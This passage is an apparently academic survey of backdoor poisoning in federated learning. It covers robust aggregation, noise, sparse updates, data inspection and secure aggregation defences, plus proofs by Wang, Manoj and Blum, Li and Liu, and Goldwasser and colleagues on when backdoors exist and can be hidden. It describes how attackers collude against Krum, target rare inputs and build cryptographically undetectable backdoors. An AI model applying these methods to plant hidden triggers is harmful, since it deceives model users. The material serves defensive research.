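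The second step removes large changes to single weights but not modest changes spread over many weights. Panda and colleagues add that attackers can collude by sending identical updates. The distance between these updates is 0, which lowers their Krum scores, while updates from honest clients with different data remain far apart.

The server must also choose *f*, although the number of attackers varies from round to round. Panda and colleagues simulated 100,000 devices, of which 2% were malicious, and drew 100 for each round. A round has two attackers on average, but a binomial calculation shows that about 32% of rounds have more than two. With *f* = 10, the server would almost never underestimate the number of attackers, but Bulyan would discard 40 of the 100 values for every weight, at least 30 of which would come from honest devices.

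### Added noise

Differential privacy is a mathematical guarantee that a result hardly depends on any one person's data. In federated learning, the server can provide it by clipping each update and adding random noise, but this usually takes enough noise to reduce accuracy noticeably. Sun and colleagues used the same procedure with much less noise, adding only as much as they found necessary to weaken backdoors. Researchers call this weak differential privacy, although *Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning* (2020) notes that it gives participants no reasonable privacy protection.

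The noise that the server adds to the model's weights does not cancel the attacker's change, because little of it lies along the direction of that change. If a model has a million weights and the server adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to each, the noise has a total length of about 0.01 × √1,000,000 = 10, but typically only about 0.01 along any one direction, including the attacker's. The noise can therefore help only if it disrupts the backdoor more than the rest of what the model has learned. It may do so when the backdoor was planted by a few small updates, but the model's correct knowledge of rare inputs could be just as fragile.

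### Changing only a few weights

SparseFed, a defence by Panda and colleagues, limits which weights can change in each round. Each device clips its update, and the server averages the updates and applies only the *k* largest changes in the average. The server stores the remaining changes and adds them to the next round's. If the average change to four weights is (0.9, −0.05, 0.4, 0.1) and *k* = 2, the server applies (0.9, 0, 0.4, 0) and stores (0, −0.05, 0, 0.1). Panda and colleagues used *k* = 1,000 for a network with 7 million weights.

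This defence assumes that attackers need to change different weights from those most honest clients change. Clipping is essential because an attacker could otherwise enlarge its changes until they entered the top *k*. The stored changes may be a weakness for rare inputs. If honest clients do not counteract an attacker's small changes to a weight, those changes could build up over several rounds until the server applies them.

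Panda and colleagues also proved a bound on how far an attack can move the final model. Let Λ be the sum of the learning rates over all rounds, *d* the number of weights, *c* a limit on how strongly updates react to changes in the model, and ρ the size of the attacker's contribution in each round. Without the top-*k* rule, the distance between the poisoned and clean models is at most

Λ (1 + dc)^Λ ρ

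With the rule, the bound becomes

Λ (1 + 2kc)^Λ (ρ + 2γ)

where γ limits the total size of the changes that the server leaves out in a round. For the network above, replacing *d* with 2*k* makes that term 3,500 times smaller. The bound concerns distance between weights, however, and two nearby models can still give different labels to a rare input. Panda and colleagues also say that it may not be tight.

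### Inspecting the data or the finished model

Defences developed for ordinary training often inspect the training examples. Two methods from 2018 use the values that training images produce in a network's hidden layers. With spectral signatures, the defender takes all images with the same label, finds the direction in which their hidden values vary most, and removes the images that lie furthest along it. With activation clustering, the defender divides each class into two groups and looks for one that is small or clearly separate from the other. Both methods require the training data and assume that poisoned images differ from the other images with the same label.

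Planes labelled as trucks may well stand out in this way, so a company that holds all its training data might catch such a backdoor, but a federated server cannot run the test. Sun and colleagues noted in 2019 that existing defences needed either to examine the training data closely or to control training fully.

Neural Cleanse, from 2019, instead tests the finished model for a trigger. For each class *t*, the defender searches for a pattern *p* and a mask *m*, which sets where the pattern covers the image, that make images *x* from other classes receive the label *t*:

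minimise loss(f((1 − m)·x + m·p), t) + λ|m|

The last term penalises large masks. If one class needs a much smaller mask than the others, the defender suspects a backdoor and has an approximation of its trigger. This method suits triggers such as a sticker that works on any image. A backdoor for Southwest planes is instead triggered by the natural appearance its target images share, which a small patch may not reproduce.

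In pruning, the defender runs clean images through the network and deletes the hidden units that stay almost inactive, assuming that the backdoor uses them. Wang and colleagues object that this needs clean data representative of all the clients, and that collecting it raises privacy concerns. The problem is worse for rare inputs, because if the clean images include no Southwest planes, a unit that helps recognise such planes correctly looks as inactive as one that mislabels them.

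Trigger reconstruction fails when the attacker adds no pattern to the input, and pruning becomes unreliable when the defender has no clean examples of the inputs the attacker targets. Edge-case backdoors usually create both conditions. A class-to-class backdoor, such as one that makes a model misclassify the digit 7, creates only the first, because any ordinary test set contains 7s.

### Secure aggregation

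Even an update can reveal something about a client's data, so secure aggregation hides the individual updates and gives the server only their total. In the usual protocol, each pair of clients agrees on a secret random number, which one client adds to its update and the other subtracts from its own. Suppose clients A, B and C have updates 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0. A and B share the secret number 5, A and C share −3, and B and C share 7.

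- A sends 1.0 + 5 − 3 = 3.0.
- B sends 1.1 − 5 + 7 = 3.1.
- C sends 2.0 + 3 − 7 = −2.0.

The server adds these and gets the correct total, 4.1, because the secret numbers cancel out. Real protocols use arithmetic that wraps around at a fixed limit, so each message on its own looks completely random.

When the server sees only the total of the updates, it cannot calculate a single update's norm, its distance from the others or its place in a sorted list. This rules out server-side clipping, Krum, Multi-Krum, Bulyan, the trimmed mean and the coordinate median in their ordinary forms. The server can still add noise to the total, apply SparseFed's top-*k* rule or inspect the finished model. Devices can clip their own updates, but a malicious device can skip that step. Sun and colleagues suggest range proofs, which let a client prove that a number lies within a limit without revealing it. At the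 time, researchers were still trying to make such proofs efficient enough.

Pillutla and colleagues designed RFA to work with secure aggregation. The server sends out an estimate of the geometric median, and each device gives its own model less weight the further it lies from that estimate. A secure average of the weighted models then yields a better estimate. A few repetitions are enough, and they require about three times as much communication as ordinary averaging. RFA assumes that each device calculates its weight honestly, so it can handle a device that trains on poisoned data or submits a corrupted model, but not one that also lies during the averaging. Pillutla and colleagues state that no method built only from secure averages can withstand an attacker who does both.

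*ByzSecAgg* (2023) proposes building a robust aggregation rule, Multi-Krum, into the cryptography used for secure aggregation. The scheme would protect clients' privacy but would still favour updates close to the majority.

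## Proofs that link backdoors to adversarial examples and to spare model capacity

How well the defences above can work depends partly on how much an attacker has to change. Limiting the size of updates will not stop an attacker if a tiny adjustment to the weights can plant a backdoor without affecting anything else. Wang and colleagues proved a bound on the size of that adjustment and related it to adversarial examples. A year later, in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, Manoj and Blum (2021) proved when an attacker can plant a backdoor just by adding training data, and related this to how much the model can learn beyond its task.

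### Theorem 1 and its proof

The theorem concerns fully connected networks, in which each layer multiplies a list of numbers by a table of weights, replaces negative results with zero and passes the list on. For an input *x*, *h*(*x*) is the list of numbers that enters one chosen layer, and *W* is that layer's table of weights. The layer computes *W h*(*x*), and the layers above it turn the result into a label.

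Suppose the attacker has *m* target inputs and a wrong label for each. Suppose also that each target *x* has an adversarial example *x* + *e*(*x*), with *e*(*x*) shorter than ε, to which the model already gives the attacker's label. The attacker changes only the chosen layer, from *W* to *W* + Δ, and wants two things:

Δ h(x) = 0 for every clean input x

Δ h(x) = W [h(x + e(x)) − h(x)] for every target input x

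The first condition keeps the layer's output on clean inputs unchanged, so their final labels stay the same. The second makes the new layer give the same output for the unaltered target as the old layer gave for the target's adversarial version, so the layers above return the attacker's label.

These are linear equations in Δ. Let *H* be the matrix with one row *h*(*x*) for each input, clean or target. If no row is a combination of the others, *H* has full row rank and the equations have a solution. The smallest one is

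Δ = W E (H Hᵀ)⁻¹ H

where *E* has a column *h*(*x* + *e*(*x*)) − *h*(*x*) for each target and a column of zeros for each clean input.

The size of Δ follows from its three factors. The norm of a matrix here is the most by which it can lengthen a vector, and the theorem assumes that every layer's weights have a norm of at most 1. A change shorter than ε in the input therefore stays shorter than ε on its way up to the chosen layer, and *m* such columns give *E* a norm of at most ε√*m*. The last factor, (*H Hᵀ*)⁻¹*H*, has norm 1/ρ, where ρ is the smallest singular value of *H*. This number is close to zero when some row is nearly a combination of the others. Together,

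‖Δ‖ ≤ ε √m / ρ

There is also a lower bound. Take a target *x* and a clean input *x′* and subtract one equation from the other. Δ must then turn the vector *h*(*x*) − *h*(*x′*) into the required change in output, so

‖Δ‖ ≥ ‖W [h(x + e(x)) − h(x)]‖ / ‖h(x) − h(x′)‖

The closer a target lies to a clean input inside the network, the larger the weight change has to be. The printed theorem puts the layer's whole output, *W h*(*x* + *e*(*x*)), in the numerator, but the proof in the longer version of the paper by Wang and colleagues supports using only the change in output. If two outputs move from (10, 9.9) to (9.9, 10), the change has length 0.14 and the whole output has length 14, so the printed bound would be about a hundred times too high.

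### An example with three weights

In a small example, a classifier labels an input by the sign of *w*·*x*, with *w* = (2, −2, 0.1). The clean points are (1, 0, 0), which scores 2, and (0, 1, 0), which scores −2. To keep both scores exactly the same, the attacker can change only the third weight.

| Target | Score before and after | New third weight | Weight change | Distance to nearest clean point |
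|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 1) | 0.1 to −0.1 | −0.1 | 0.2 | 1.41 |
| (1, 0, 0.1) | 2.01 to −0.1 | −21 | 21.1 | 0.1 |

The target (1, 0, 0.1) differs from a clean point only in its small third coordinate. To move the target's score by 2.11, the attacker needs a weight change of 2.11 / 0.1 = 21.1, which is exactly the lower bound.

The theorem assumes a weight norm of at most 1, but this *w* has a norm of 2.83. Dividing all the weights by 2.83 satisfies the assumption without changing any label. The two weight changes shrink to 0.07 and 7.5, but the larger is still about a hundred times the smaller.

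An attacker only needs to preserve the labels of clean points, not their scores. With the weights (0.01, −2, −1.1), both clean points keep their labels and (1, 0, 0.1) scores −0.1. This changes the weights by only 2.3 instead of 21.1. However, the clean point (1, 0, 0) now scores 0.01, and the nearly identical point (1, 0, 0.01) gets the wrong label. The backdoor therefore also affects points near the target, where a test might detect it.

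The lower bound therefore applies only to attacks that reproduce every clean output exactly. In the conference version, Wang and colleagues conclude that the change to the model "cannot be small" when clean and target points lie close together. In the longer version, they conclude only that this construction fails in that case, which is what they prove.

Wang and colleagues use the lower bound to justify attacking rare inputs. This is a reasonable heuristic, but the theorem contains no probabilities. It applies to any target set, and the bound depends on distance inside the network. A network that correctly recognises Southwest planes as planes may well represent them much like other planes, which would make the lower bound high even though the training data contain none.

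### Do real networks meet the conditions?

A matrix can't have more independent rows than columns, so full row rank requires at least as many units feeding the layer as there are clean and target inputs combined. The networks in the paper's experiments are far too narrow for this. The last layer of the CIFAR-10 network receives 512 numbers, while the training set has 50,000 images and the attacker adds 784. The tweet model has 200 hidden units for 389,600 tweets. Earlier layers of the image network are wider, but the largest input to any of them has 16,384 numbers, according to the layer sizes that Wang and colleagues list, which is still too few. Those layers are also convolutions, which reuse the same few weights across the image, so an attacker could not set the weights freely as the proof requires.

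If the condition fails so badly that the clean images' activations span all 512 dimensions, the only Δ that leaves every clean output unchanged is zero, so no exact backdoor can be planted in that layer. An approximate backdoor may still exist, but the theorem does not cover it. The theorem could be applied to a few hundred images instead of the whole dataset, but it would then guarantee unchanged outputs only on those images.

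One NeurIPS reviewer of the paper by Wang and colleagues noted that activations in real networks are generally highly correlated and have much lower rank than the layer's width. The reviewer asked whether this made the upper bound vacuous.

It probably does, even in a layer wide enough for full rank. If two inputs have activations a distance *r* apart, ρ is at most *r*/√2. Suppose a dataset contains one pair of near-duplicates with *r* = 0.1, so that ρ is at most 0.071. With ε = 0.5 and the 784 Southwest images as targets, √*m* is 28 and the bound is at least 0.5 × 28 / 0.071, or about 200. Wang and colleagues clipped updates at a norm of 2 in their CIFAR-10 experiments, and a guarantee that some backdoor exists within a distance of 200 does not establish whether one exists within 2.

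### What adversarial examples add

The proof depends mainly on *H* having full row rank. When the rows of *H* are independent, the equations have a solution for any outputs the attacker chooses, so the attacker doesn't need an adversarial example. To have a plane classified as a truck, the attacker could require the layer to produce for the plane the same output it now produces for an ordinary photograph of a truck.

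The paper says a backdoor "exists" for a network if some set of weights gives the right label to every clean input and the attacker's label to every target. The definition doesn't limit how far these weights can be from the current ones, so whether a backdoor exists depends on the network's architecture and the data, not on its current weights. The paper defines an adversarial example as any input within ε of the original input that gets the attacker's label, so a photograph of a truck counts as an adversarial version of a plane if ε is large enough.

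Adversarial examples therefore affect only the size of the bound. If a small change to each input is enough to fool the model, a correspondingly small change to the weights is enough too, provided ρ is not tiny.

Wang and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion, that protecting a model from backdoors can be no easier than protecting it from adversarial examples. This holds for one demanding kind of defence, a proof that no weights near the current ones contain a backdoor. Such a proof would imply a limit on adversarial examples. But a server in federated learning only needs to keep training from reaching weights that contain a backdoor, even if such weights exist nearby, and the theorem doesn't cover which weights training reaches.

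The theorem shows only that adversarial examples imply backdoors, so a model without adversarial examples could still have a backdoor. For example, a model could label every Southwest plane, and every slightly altered version of one, as a "truck". Small alterations would never change its answer on these planes, but the answer would always be wrong.

Manoj and Blum write that, within the original paper's framework, the existence of adversarial perturbations implies the existence of edge-case backdoors. This is more accurate than the summary by Panda and colleagues, which calls backdoors from the low-probability part of the distribution a "byproduct" of adversarial examples. "Byproduct" suggests that adversarial examples cause the backdoors, but the theorem uses them to bound a weight change that full rank already makes possible. The theorem also isn't specific to low-probability inputs.

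### Spare capacity

Theorem 1 suits model poisoning, where the attacker edits the weights directly. Manoj and Blum consider an attacker who can only add training examples. Their setting has two labels and a family of classifiers that includes *h**, which labels everything correctly. The learner chooses the classifier in the family that makes the fewest errors on the training set. The attacker picks a patch, which is a change to the input that doesn't alter its true label. The attacker then applies the patch to random examples of one class, gives them the other label and adds them to the training set. The attack succeeds if some classifier in the family fits all the clean and poisoned examples perfectly, and if the classifier the learner chooses gives the attacker's label to nearly all new patched inputs.

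Whether this is possible depends on what they call memorisation capacity. Suppose we can find *k* separate sets of inputs such that, however we label these sets, the family contains a classifier that

- gives each set the label we chose for it, and
- still agrees with *h** on ordinary data with probability 1.

The memorisation capacity is the largest such *k*, and it measures the capacity left over after the classifier has learned its task. It can't exceed the family's VC dimension, a standard measure of total capacity equal to the largest number of points that the family can label in every possible way.

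The three-weight classifier has spare capacity if the true label depends only on the first two coordinates and the third is 0 in all ordinary data. The third weight then doesn't affect the score of any ordinary point, so an attacker can use "add 1 to the third coordinate" as a trigger. With weights (2, −2, −3), the clean point (1, 0, 0) scores 2, but the patched point (1, 0, 1) scores −1. In general, if the data occupy only *s* of *d* dimensions, linear classifiers have a memorisation capacity of at least *d* − *s*. Manoj and Blum also prove that if *d* is large enough compared with *s*, a randomly chosen direction will very probably work as a trigger, so the attacker doesn't need to know what the data look like.

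Suppose a linear classifier's boundary must pass through the origin and ordinary data are spread over every part of a convex region around the origin. The capacity is then 0, because turning the boundary by any angle mislabels a wedge of ordinary inputs. In other problems, a backdoor is possible even when ordinary data fill the space. Suppose inputs are numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the family contains every rule that switches label at most *d* times. If the true rule switches *s* times, the capacity is at least (*d* − *s*)/2, rounded down, because an exception at a single point takes two switches, one to leave the true label and one to return. For example, allowing 9 switches for a task that needs 3 leaves room for three exceptions.

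Manoj and Blum's main result is that the attack is possible if the memorisation capacity for patched inputs is at least 1, and impossible if it is 0. With a capacity of *k*, the attacker can plant *k* backdoors with different triggers at once. The number of poisoned examples that suffices is of the order of

(V + log(1/δ)) / ε_adv

where *V* is the VC dimension, δ the chance that the attack fails and ε_adv the share of patched inputs on which the backdoor may miss. The number of clean examples does not appear. As the training set grows, the attacker can succeed with a smaller and smaller share of it.

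This explains why backdoors exist more cleanly than Theorem 1 does, but it differs from the attacks on federated learning in two ways. The first is the kind of input it covers. The altered classifier must agree with *h** with probability 1 however we label the memorised sets, so those sets must have probability 0. Wang and colleagues meant to exclude such sets from their edge cases. The theory covers a sunglasses trigger that no ordinary photograph contains, but narrowly excludes a Southwest plane that appears once in 100,000 photographs. A version that allowed a tiny disagreement would presumably cover such planes.

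The other gap is that the formula gives a sufficient number of poisoned examples, but one far larger than neural networks need. The VC dimension of a network with millions of weights can itself run into the millions, and the formula then requires more poisoned examples than there are images in most datasets, whereas Chen and colleagues needed 57. Manoj and Blum acknowledge in a footnote that VC dimension arguments do not explain how neural networks generalise.

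### When adversarial training exposes a backdoor

Adversarial training searches for the small change to each training image that most increases the model's loss, then trains the model on the changed image with the original label. This is meant to make the model give the same label to an image and to all slightly changed versions of it.

Poisoned examples interfere with adversarial training. Suppose the data contain a 3 labelled "3" and a similar 3, with a faint X in the corner, labelled "0". An ordinary learner fits both labels by using the X. But the image with the X lies in the neighbourhood of the image without it, so an adversarial learner has to label that neighbourhood both "3" and "0". No classifier can do this, so the adversarial learner is left with errors it can't remove.

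Manoj and Blum prove that if the learner knows which patches the attacker might use, can minimise the error under the worst of them, and has enough data, then with high probability it either obtains a classifier that resists the backdoor or finds so much remaining error that it rejects the training set as corrupted.

*Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* tests the idea on MNIST digits, using an X in the top left corner as the trigger. Its appendix gives results for a backdoor that makes the model classify other digits as 0. The robust error is the share of training images that the model gets wrong under the worst alteration the researchers' search found.

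| Poisoned share of training set | Ordinary training: training error | Ordinary training: attack success | Adversarial training: training error | Adversarial training: robust training error | Adversarial training: attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1% | 0% | 2% | 9% | 0% |
| 5% | 1% | 100% | 7% | 13% | 0% |
| 15% | 1% | 100% | 17% | 24% | 1% |
| 20% | 1% | 100% | 22% | 27% | 0% |
| 30% | 1% | 100% | 33% | 41% | 5% |

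Under ordinary training, the backdoor always worked and could not be detected from the training error. Under adversarial training, the training error rose by roughly the poisoned share of the data, which suggests that the network did not fit the poisoned images. The backdoor almost never worked, with a success rate of at most 6% across all ten choices of target digit. Error on clean test digits rose only from 2% to 3% with a fifth of the data poisoned.

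Robust training protects against backdoors better than it detects them. At 5% poisoning, the robust training error was 13% instead of 9%, and a defender who had never trained on a clean copy of the data would have no reason to find 13% suspicious. In the attacks on federated learning, the poisoned share is often even smaller.

The argument fails at an earlier step for natural target inputs, because it requires a correctly labelled image within the allowed alteration of each poisoned one. In the MNIST trial, that limit was 0.3 per pixel on a scale from 0 to 1, and the faint X stayed within it. A photograph of a Southwest plane differs from every image in CIFAR-10 by far more than that. If every such plane in the data is labelled "truck", no nearby image has a conflicting label, and adversarial training would teach the model to call these planes trucks even when slightly altered. Correctly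 labelled photographs of Southwest planes from honest clients could conflict with the attacker's labels, but usually only if they matched the attacker's photographs almost pixel for pixel.

### Filtering and robust learning

Manoj and Blum prove that, under their assumptions, training safely on a poisoned set is nearly equivalent to finding and deleting the poisoned examples, so a learner would gain little by skipping that step.

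In one direction, suppose a filter keeps almost all the clean examples and removes enough poisoned ones that some classifier has low robust error on what remains. Adversarial training on the remaining data then gives a classifier that resists the backdoor on new inputs. The theorem holds when up to a third of the original data is poisoned.

For the other direction, suppose a learner can obtain a robust classifier despite the poison. This classifier gives patched images their true labels, so it disagrees with the false labels in the training set and can be used to find and remove the poisoned examples. To filter a set with a poisoned share of α, where α is at most one sixth, the proof needs a learner that can withstand a share of 2α. Manoj and Blum attribute this factor of two to their analysis.

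The equivalence concerns how much data each problem needs. It extends to computing time only when the learner can minimise robust error efficiently. Researchers know how to do this for linear classifiers with simple sets of patches, but not for neural networks in general.

Both directions also assume that the defender knows the set of possible patches. Some assumption of this kind seems unavoidable. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) shows that without structural information about the training data, nobody can distinguish a backdoor from a naturally occurring feature. The paper then builds a detector by assuming that the backdoor is the strongest feature in the data. That is plausible for a bright patch that always comes with the same label. It is less clear for an airline's colours, which are a natural feature that only the false label makes into a backdoor.

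### Whether training finds the backdoor

Training may not find a classifier with a backdoor, even if one exists. Manoj and Blum assume a learner that always finds the best fit to the data, and Wang and colleagues solve for the weights directly. Neural networks instead learn by gradient descent, in many small steps, and may stop before they have learned a weak pattern.

Li and Liu (2024), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Backdoor Poisoning Attacks in Convolutional Neural Networks*, follow those steps in a simplified two-layer network. Each image consists of several patches. One patch contains one of *K* equally common features that reveal the true class, and in poisoned images another patch contains the trigger. Of *n* training images, *n*ₚ are poisoned. Li and Liu estimate how long the network takes to pick up the trigger and how long it takes to pick up the features. Leaving out constants,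 the ratio of the two times is

(n − nₚ) / (nₚ K) × (‖u‖ / ‖v‖)³

where ‖*u*‖ is the strength of a feature and ‖*v*‖ that of the trigger.

With 10 features and 1% of the images poisoned, a trigger as strong as a feature takes about ten times as long to learn as the features do. A trigger three times as strong takes about a third of the time. More features also help the attacker, because each feature then appears in fewer images and the network learns it more slowly.

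Li and Liu's analysis also covers how fast a model learns a backdoor, which the existence proofs leave out. That speed depends on the poisoned examples' share of the data, whereas only their number matters in Manoj and Blum's theorem. A trainer who stops early may therefore avoid a backdoor that the same data would eventually have produced. The analysis is strongly simplified, though. In this part, Li and Liu remove all noise and assume that the trigger barely overlaps with the useful features and that one trainer has all the data. Their comparison of learning times does not capture federated learning, where the attacker's examples come and go while honest updates keep pulling the weights back.

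### Random labels and the long tail

The best-known evidence that real networks have spare capacity comes from *Understanding Deep Learning Requires Rethinking Generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2017). The paper showed that large networks could perfectly fit training images whose labels had been replaced with random ones. A network that can memorise random labels for a whole dataset very likely has the capacity to memorise a few hundred false ones.

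The CIFAR-10 network that Wang and colleagues attacked has about 9.2 million weights by their list of layers, or more than 180 per training image. Its last layer is much too narrow for Theorem 1, but the network as a whole may still have plenty of spare capacity for a backdoor. Wang and colleagues argue from the random-label result that larger networks should be easier to attack, and their experiment with wider and thinner networks supported this.

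Manoj and Blum distinguish memorisation capacity from the ability to fit random labels, and count only capacity on top of the task. A backdoored network must still perform its task on new inputs, whereas a network trained on random labels has no real task. The random-label experiments also show the network the same false labels repeatedly, with no correct copies to compete with them. In federated learning, an attacker's false labels do compete with correct ones if the target inputs are common.

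A defender might try to remove the spare capacity by using a smaller network or a training method that avoids memorising odd examples. Vitaly Feldman's long-tail theory suggests that this would reduce accuracy. Feldman argues that real data contain many small groups of unusual examples, which together make up a large part of the data. If a group has only one member in the training set, the learner can't distinguish a rare example from a mistake. Memorising its label is still better on average, because more members of the group will appear later.

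In an invented example, a tenth of all images belong to 5,000 rare groups, each with a frequency of 1 in 50,000. In a training set of 50,000 images, about 37% of these groups, or 1,840, will appear exactly once. If a model must memorise that single example to recognise the rest of the group, one that does not memorise loses 1,840/50,000, or 3.7 percentage points of accuracy. Feldman and Zhang (2020) tested the theory on neural networks in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, and Manoj and Blum describe the result as experimental validation.

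The theory is about learning in general, not attacks, but it helps explain why edge-case backdoors are hard to defend against. Memorising a single unusual example usually helps a model, because most such examples are labelled correctly, and an attacker who mislabels rare inputs exploits this. However, the Southwest attack used 784 images of one airline's planes rather than a single odd example, so a defender who could see the data would not have to stop the model from memorising rare examples to remove them.

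## Proofs that backdoors can be hard to detect

A defender might find a backdoor in a network by examining the finished model. Wang and colleagues give two propositions meant to show that this is difficult. Researchers have since used cryptography to prove stronger results, while others have identified conditions under which a defender can still succeed. Most of this work concerns a user who receives a model from an untrustworthy supplier, so only part of it applies to federated learning.

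### Checking a network against the truth

In Proposition 1, the defender has a network *f* and knows the true labelling *g*, which gives the correct output for every input. The inputs are lists of *n* numbers between 0 and 1. Wang and colleagues prove that deciding whether *f* and *g* agree on all inputs is NP-hard. An efficient method for deciding this would give an efficient method for every problem whose solutions are easy to check, and most computer scientists believe that no such method exists.

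The proof turns a standard hard problem, 3-SAT, into a network. A 3-SAT problem is a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c", and solving it means finding true or false values for the variables that satisfy every clause. For each variable *x*, the network computes two numbers:

true(x) = max(2x − 1, 0)

false(x) = max(1 − 2x, 0)

For each clause, it adds the three relevant numbers and caps the sum at 1. It then adds up the *m* clauses, subtracts *m* − 1 and replaces a negative result with 0. The true labelling *g* is 0 everywhere. For the two clauses "a or b or c" and "not a or not b or c", some inputs give these outputs:

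| a, b, c | First clause | Second clause | Network output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9, 0.1, 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.6 |

Rounding every input to 0 or 1 never lowers a positive output, so *f* differs from *g* somewhere exactly when the clauses have a solution. If they have only one solution, all inputs where *f* and *g* differ lie in one corner of the input space, whose volume is at most 2⁻ⁿ. With 30 variables, a random input would fall in that corner less than once in a billion tries on average.

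NP-hardness is a worst-case result. No efficient method works for every network (unless P = NP), but training may never produce the difficult ones. The question is also a poor test for backdoors, because real networks make ordinary mistakes. The CIFAR-10 model that Wang and colleagues attacked was 77.68% accurate before the attack, so a defender could use a single misclassified photograph to show that it differs from the truth, without learning anything about backdoors. A defender who had *g* could also use it in place of the network.

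### Backdoors in a tiny region

Proposition 2 concerns defenders who search for a backdoor by following gradients. The gradient at an input measures how fast the network's output changes as each input number changes. A defender can start from an ordinary image and repeatedly alter it in the direction that changes the output fastest.

Wang and colleagues assume that inputs are spread uniformly over all lists of *n* numbers between 0 and 1. With x̄ for the average of the numbers in an input, they compare two functions:

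f(x) = max(x̄ − 1, 0)

g(x) = max(x̄ − 1/2, 0)

The average cannot exceed 1, so *f* is always 0, while *g* is positive whenever the average is above 1/2. The longer version of the paper puts the probability of that region at no more than exp(−*n*/2). This is a mistake, because the region is half of the input space. Replacing every number *x* by 1 − *x* turns an input with an average above 1/2 into one with an average below it, so the two halves are equally likely. The proof cites Hoeffding's inequality, which in this case gives

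P(x̄ ≥ 1/2 + t) ≤ exp(−2nt²)

At a threshold of 1/2, *t* is 0 and the bound is 1, which is trivial. A bound of exp(−*n*/2) needs a threshold of 1, at which *f* and *g* are the same function. In the conference version, Wang and colleagues write "vanishingly small measure" instead of "exponentially small measure", but that is also wrong for a threshold of 1/2.

Setting the threshold to 3/4 easily repairs the proposition. Then *t* is 1/4 and the probability is at most exp(−*n*/8). For an image of 28 by 28 pixels, *n* is 784 and the bound is about 3 × 10⁻⁴³. At a typical input, both functions equal 0 and stay at 0 when any pixel changes slightly. The gradient is therefore 0, so the search never leaves its starting point.

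Other searches would find this region easily. Suppose the model is the function with the extra region and the truth is 0 everywhere. Anyone who reads the model's weights can see that it averages the pixels and responds above 3/4, so a plain white image will trigger it. A gradient search also works if it follows x̄ − 3/4 before the network replaces negative values with 0, because this quantity rises with every pixel at every input. So the claim that no gradient-based technique can find the backdoor is too strong even for the repaired example.

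One NeurIPS reviewer of the paper by Wang and colleagues asked how strong the assumption of uniform data was. It is very strong, because images drawn uniformly look like static, and at 784 pixels nearly all have an average brightness within 0.03 of 1/2. The handwritten digits in the experiments average about 0.13, and photographs vary widely. The example also has only one unit, whereas a trained network has many units active on any image, so the network's gradient is rarely exactly 0.

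Ordinary tests rarely include rare inputs, and the proposition captures this difficulty. But a tester who thinks of trying a Southwest plane can find a photograph of one in seconds. To hide a backdoor from someone who knows what to look for, the attacker needs target inputs that nobody else can produce.

### Backdoors built on digital signatures

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) used cryptography to obtain such inputs. In their example, a bank pays a company to train a model that approves or rejects loan applications. The company keeps a secret key that lets it turn any rejection into an approval by changing a few unimportant details, such as the last digits of the amount requested.

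The backdoor uses a digital signature, a string that only the holder of a secret key can compute for a given message but anyone can check with a public key. The attacker builds the backdoor in three steps.

1. Treat one part of every input as a message and another part as a place for a signature.
2. Add a check to the model that uses the public key to test whether the signature matches the message.
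3. If it matches, give the output the attacker wants. If not, give the original model's output.

An ordinary application contains no valid signature, so the model behaves normally. If exactly one 256-bit string is valid for each message, random bits match it with probability about 10⁻⁷⁷.

Without the secret key, no efficient algorithm can find an input on which the backdoored model differs from the original, even when given other backdoored inputs. The proof assumes only that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute and hard to reverse, and it works for any classifier. However, the attacker does not try to hide the check added to the model. Someone who reads the weights might recognise it and reject the model, though they still could not trigger the backdoor.

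More training may not remove a backdoor. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues prove that anyone can convert a network into one of similar size, with one more layer, that computes the same function but has a gradient of 0 for every weight under every loss function. Gradient descent then leaves the network, including any backdoor, unchanged. A user who tried to retrain it would presumably notice that the weights stayed the same.

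Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues also point out that backdoored inputs must have a vanishing probability under the ordinary data, since otherwise clean accuracy would fall. These inputs must therefore be rare for a backdoor to be undetectable in the paper's sense, but rarity is not enough. Edge-case backdoors target rare inputs, but anyone can collect those inputs and test the model on them.

### When the defender can read the weights

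Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues have a stronger result for a method called random Fourier features, in which the defender cannot detect the backdoor even with the weights and the training data. The method produces a classifier of the form

label = sign of Σᵢ wᵢ cos(2π(gᵢ·x + bᵢ))

An honest trainer draws the vectors *gᵢ* at random from a normal distribution and trains only the weights *wᵢ*. The attacker follows the same procedure but draws the *gᵢ* from a slightly different distribution, so that adding a secret vector to *x* shifts every angle by about half a turn. Half a turn reverses the sign of a cosine, so every term in the sum changes sign and the label flips.

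To notice the difference, a defender would have to distinguish the attacker's *gᵢ* from normally distributed ones. Doing so is at least as hard as finding approximately shortest vectors in arbitrary lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Much of the cryptography meant to withstand quantum computers relies on similar problems.

A similar proof covers networks with one hidden layer of random ReLU units. It relies on the hardness of sparse PCA, the problem of detecting whether random data vary slightly more than expected along an unknown direction with few non-zero entries.

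In both cases the attacker has to control the random numbers used in training. A client could prevent the attack by supplying those numbers and verifying the rest of the computation. The backdoor is also easy to copy, because subtracting an original input from its backdoored version reveals the secret vector. The first layer stays random in both cases, whereas in most neural networks every layer is trained.

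It is also unclear how much advantage the secret key gives its owner. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues argue that their backdoor needs much smaller changes to the input than naturally occurring adversarial examples do. In *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) reply that the 2022 analysis never checked what someone without the key could achieve, and that for the lattice-based construction an efficient attacker without the key can do better than the key's owner. If they are right, the proof still shows that the tampering is undetectable, but the tampering gives the key's owner no real advantage.

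None of these proofs covers a malicious client in federated learning, who controls neither the initial random numbers nor the final weights. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues expect backdoors planted through poisoned data to usually be detectable under their definition, because existing defences can find the poisoned examples by analysing hidden values. A federated server cannot run those defences, so it may miss a backdoor that is detectable in principle.

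### Certifying adversarial robustness

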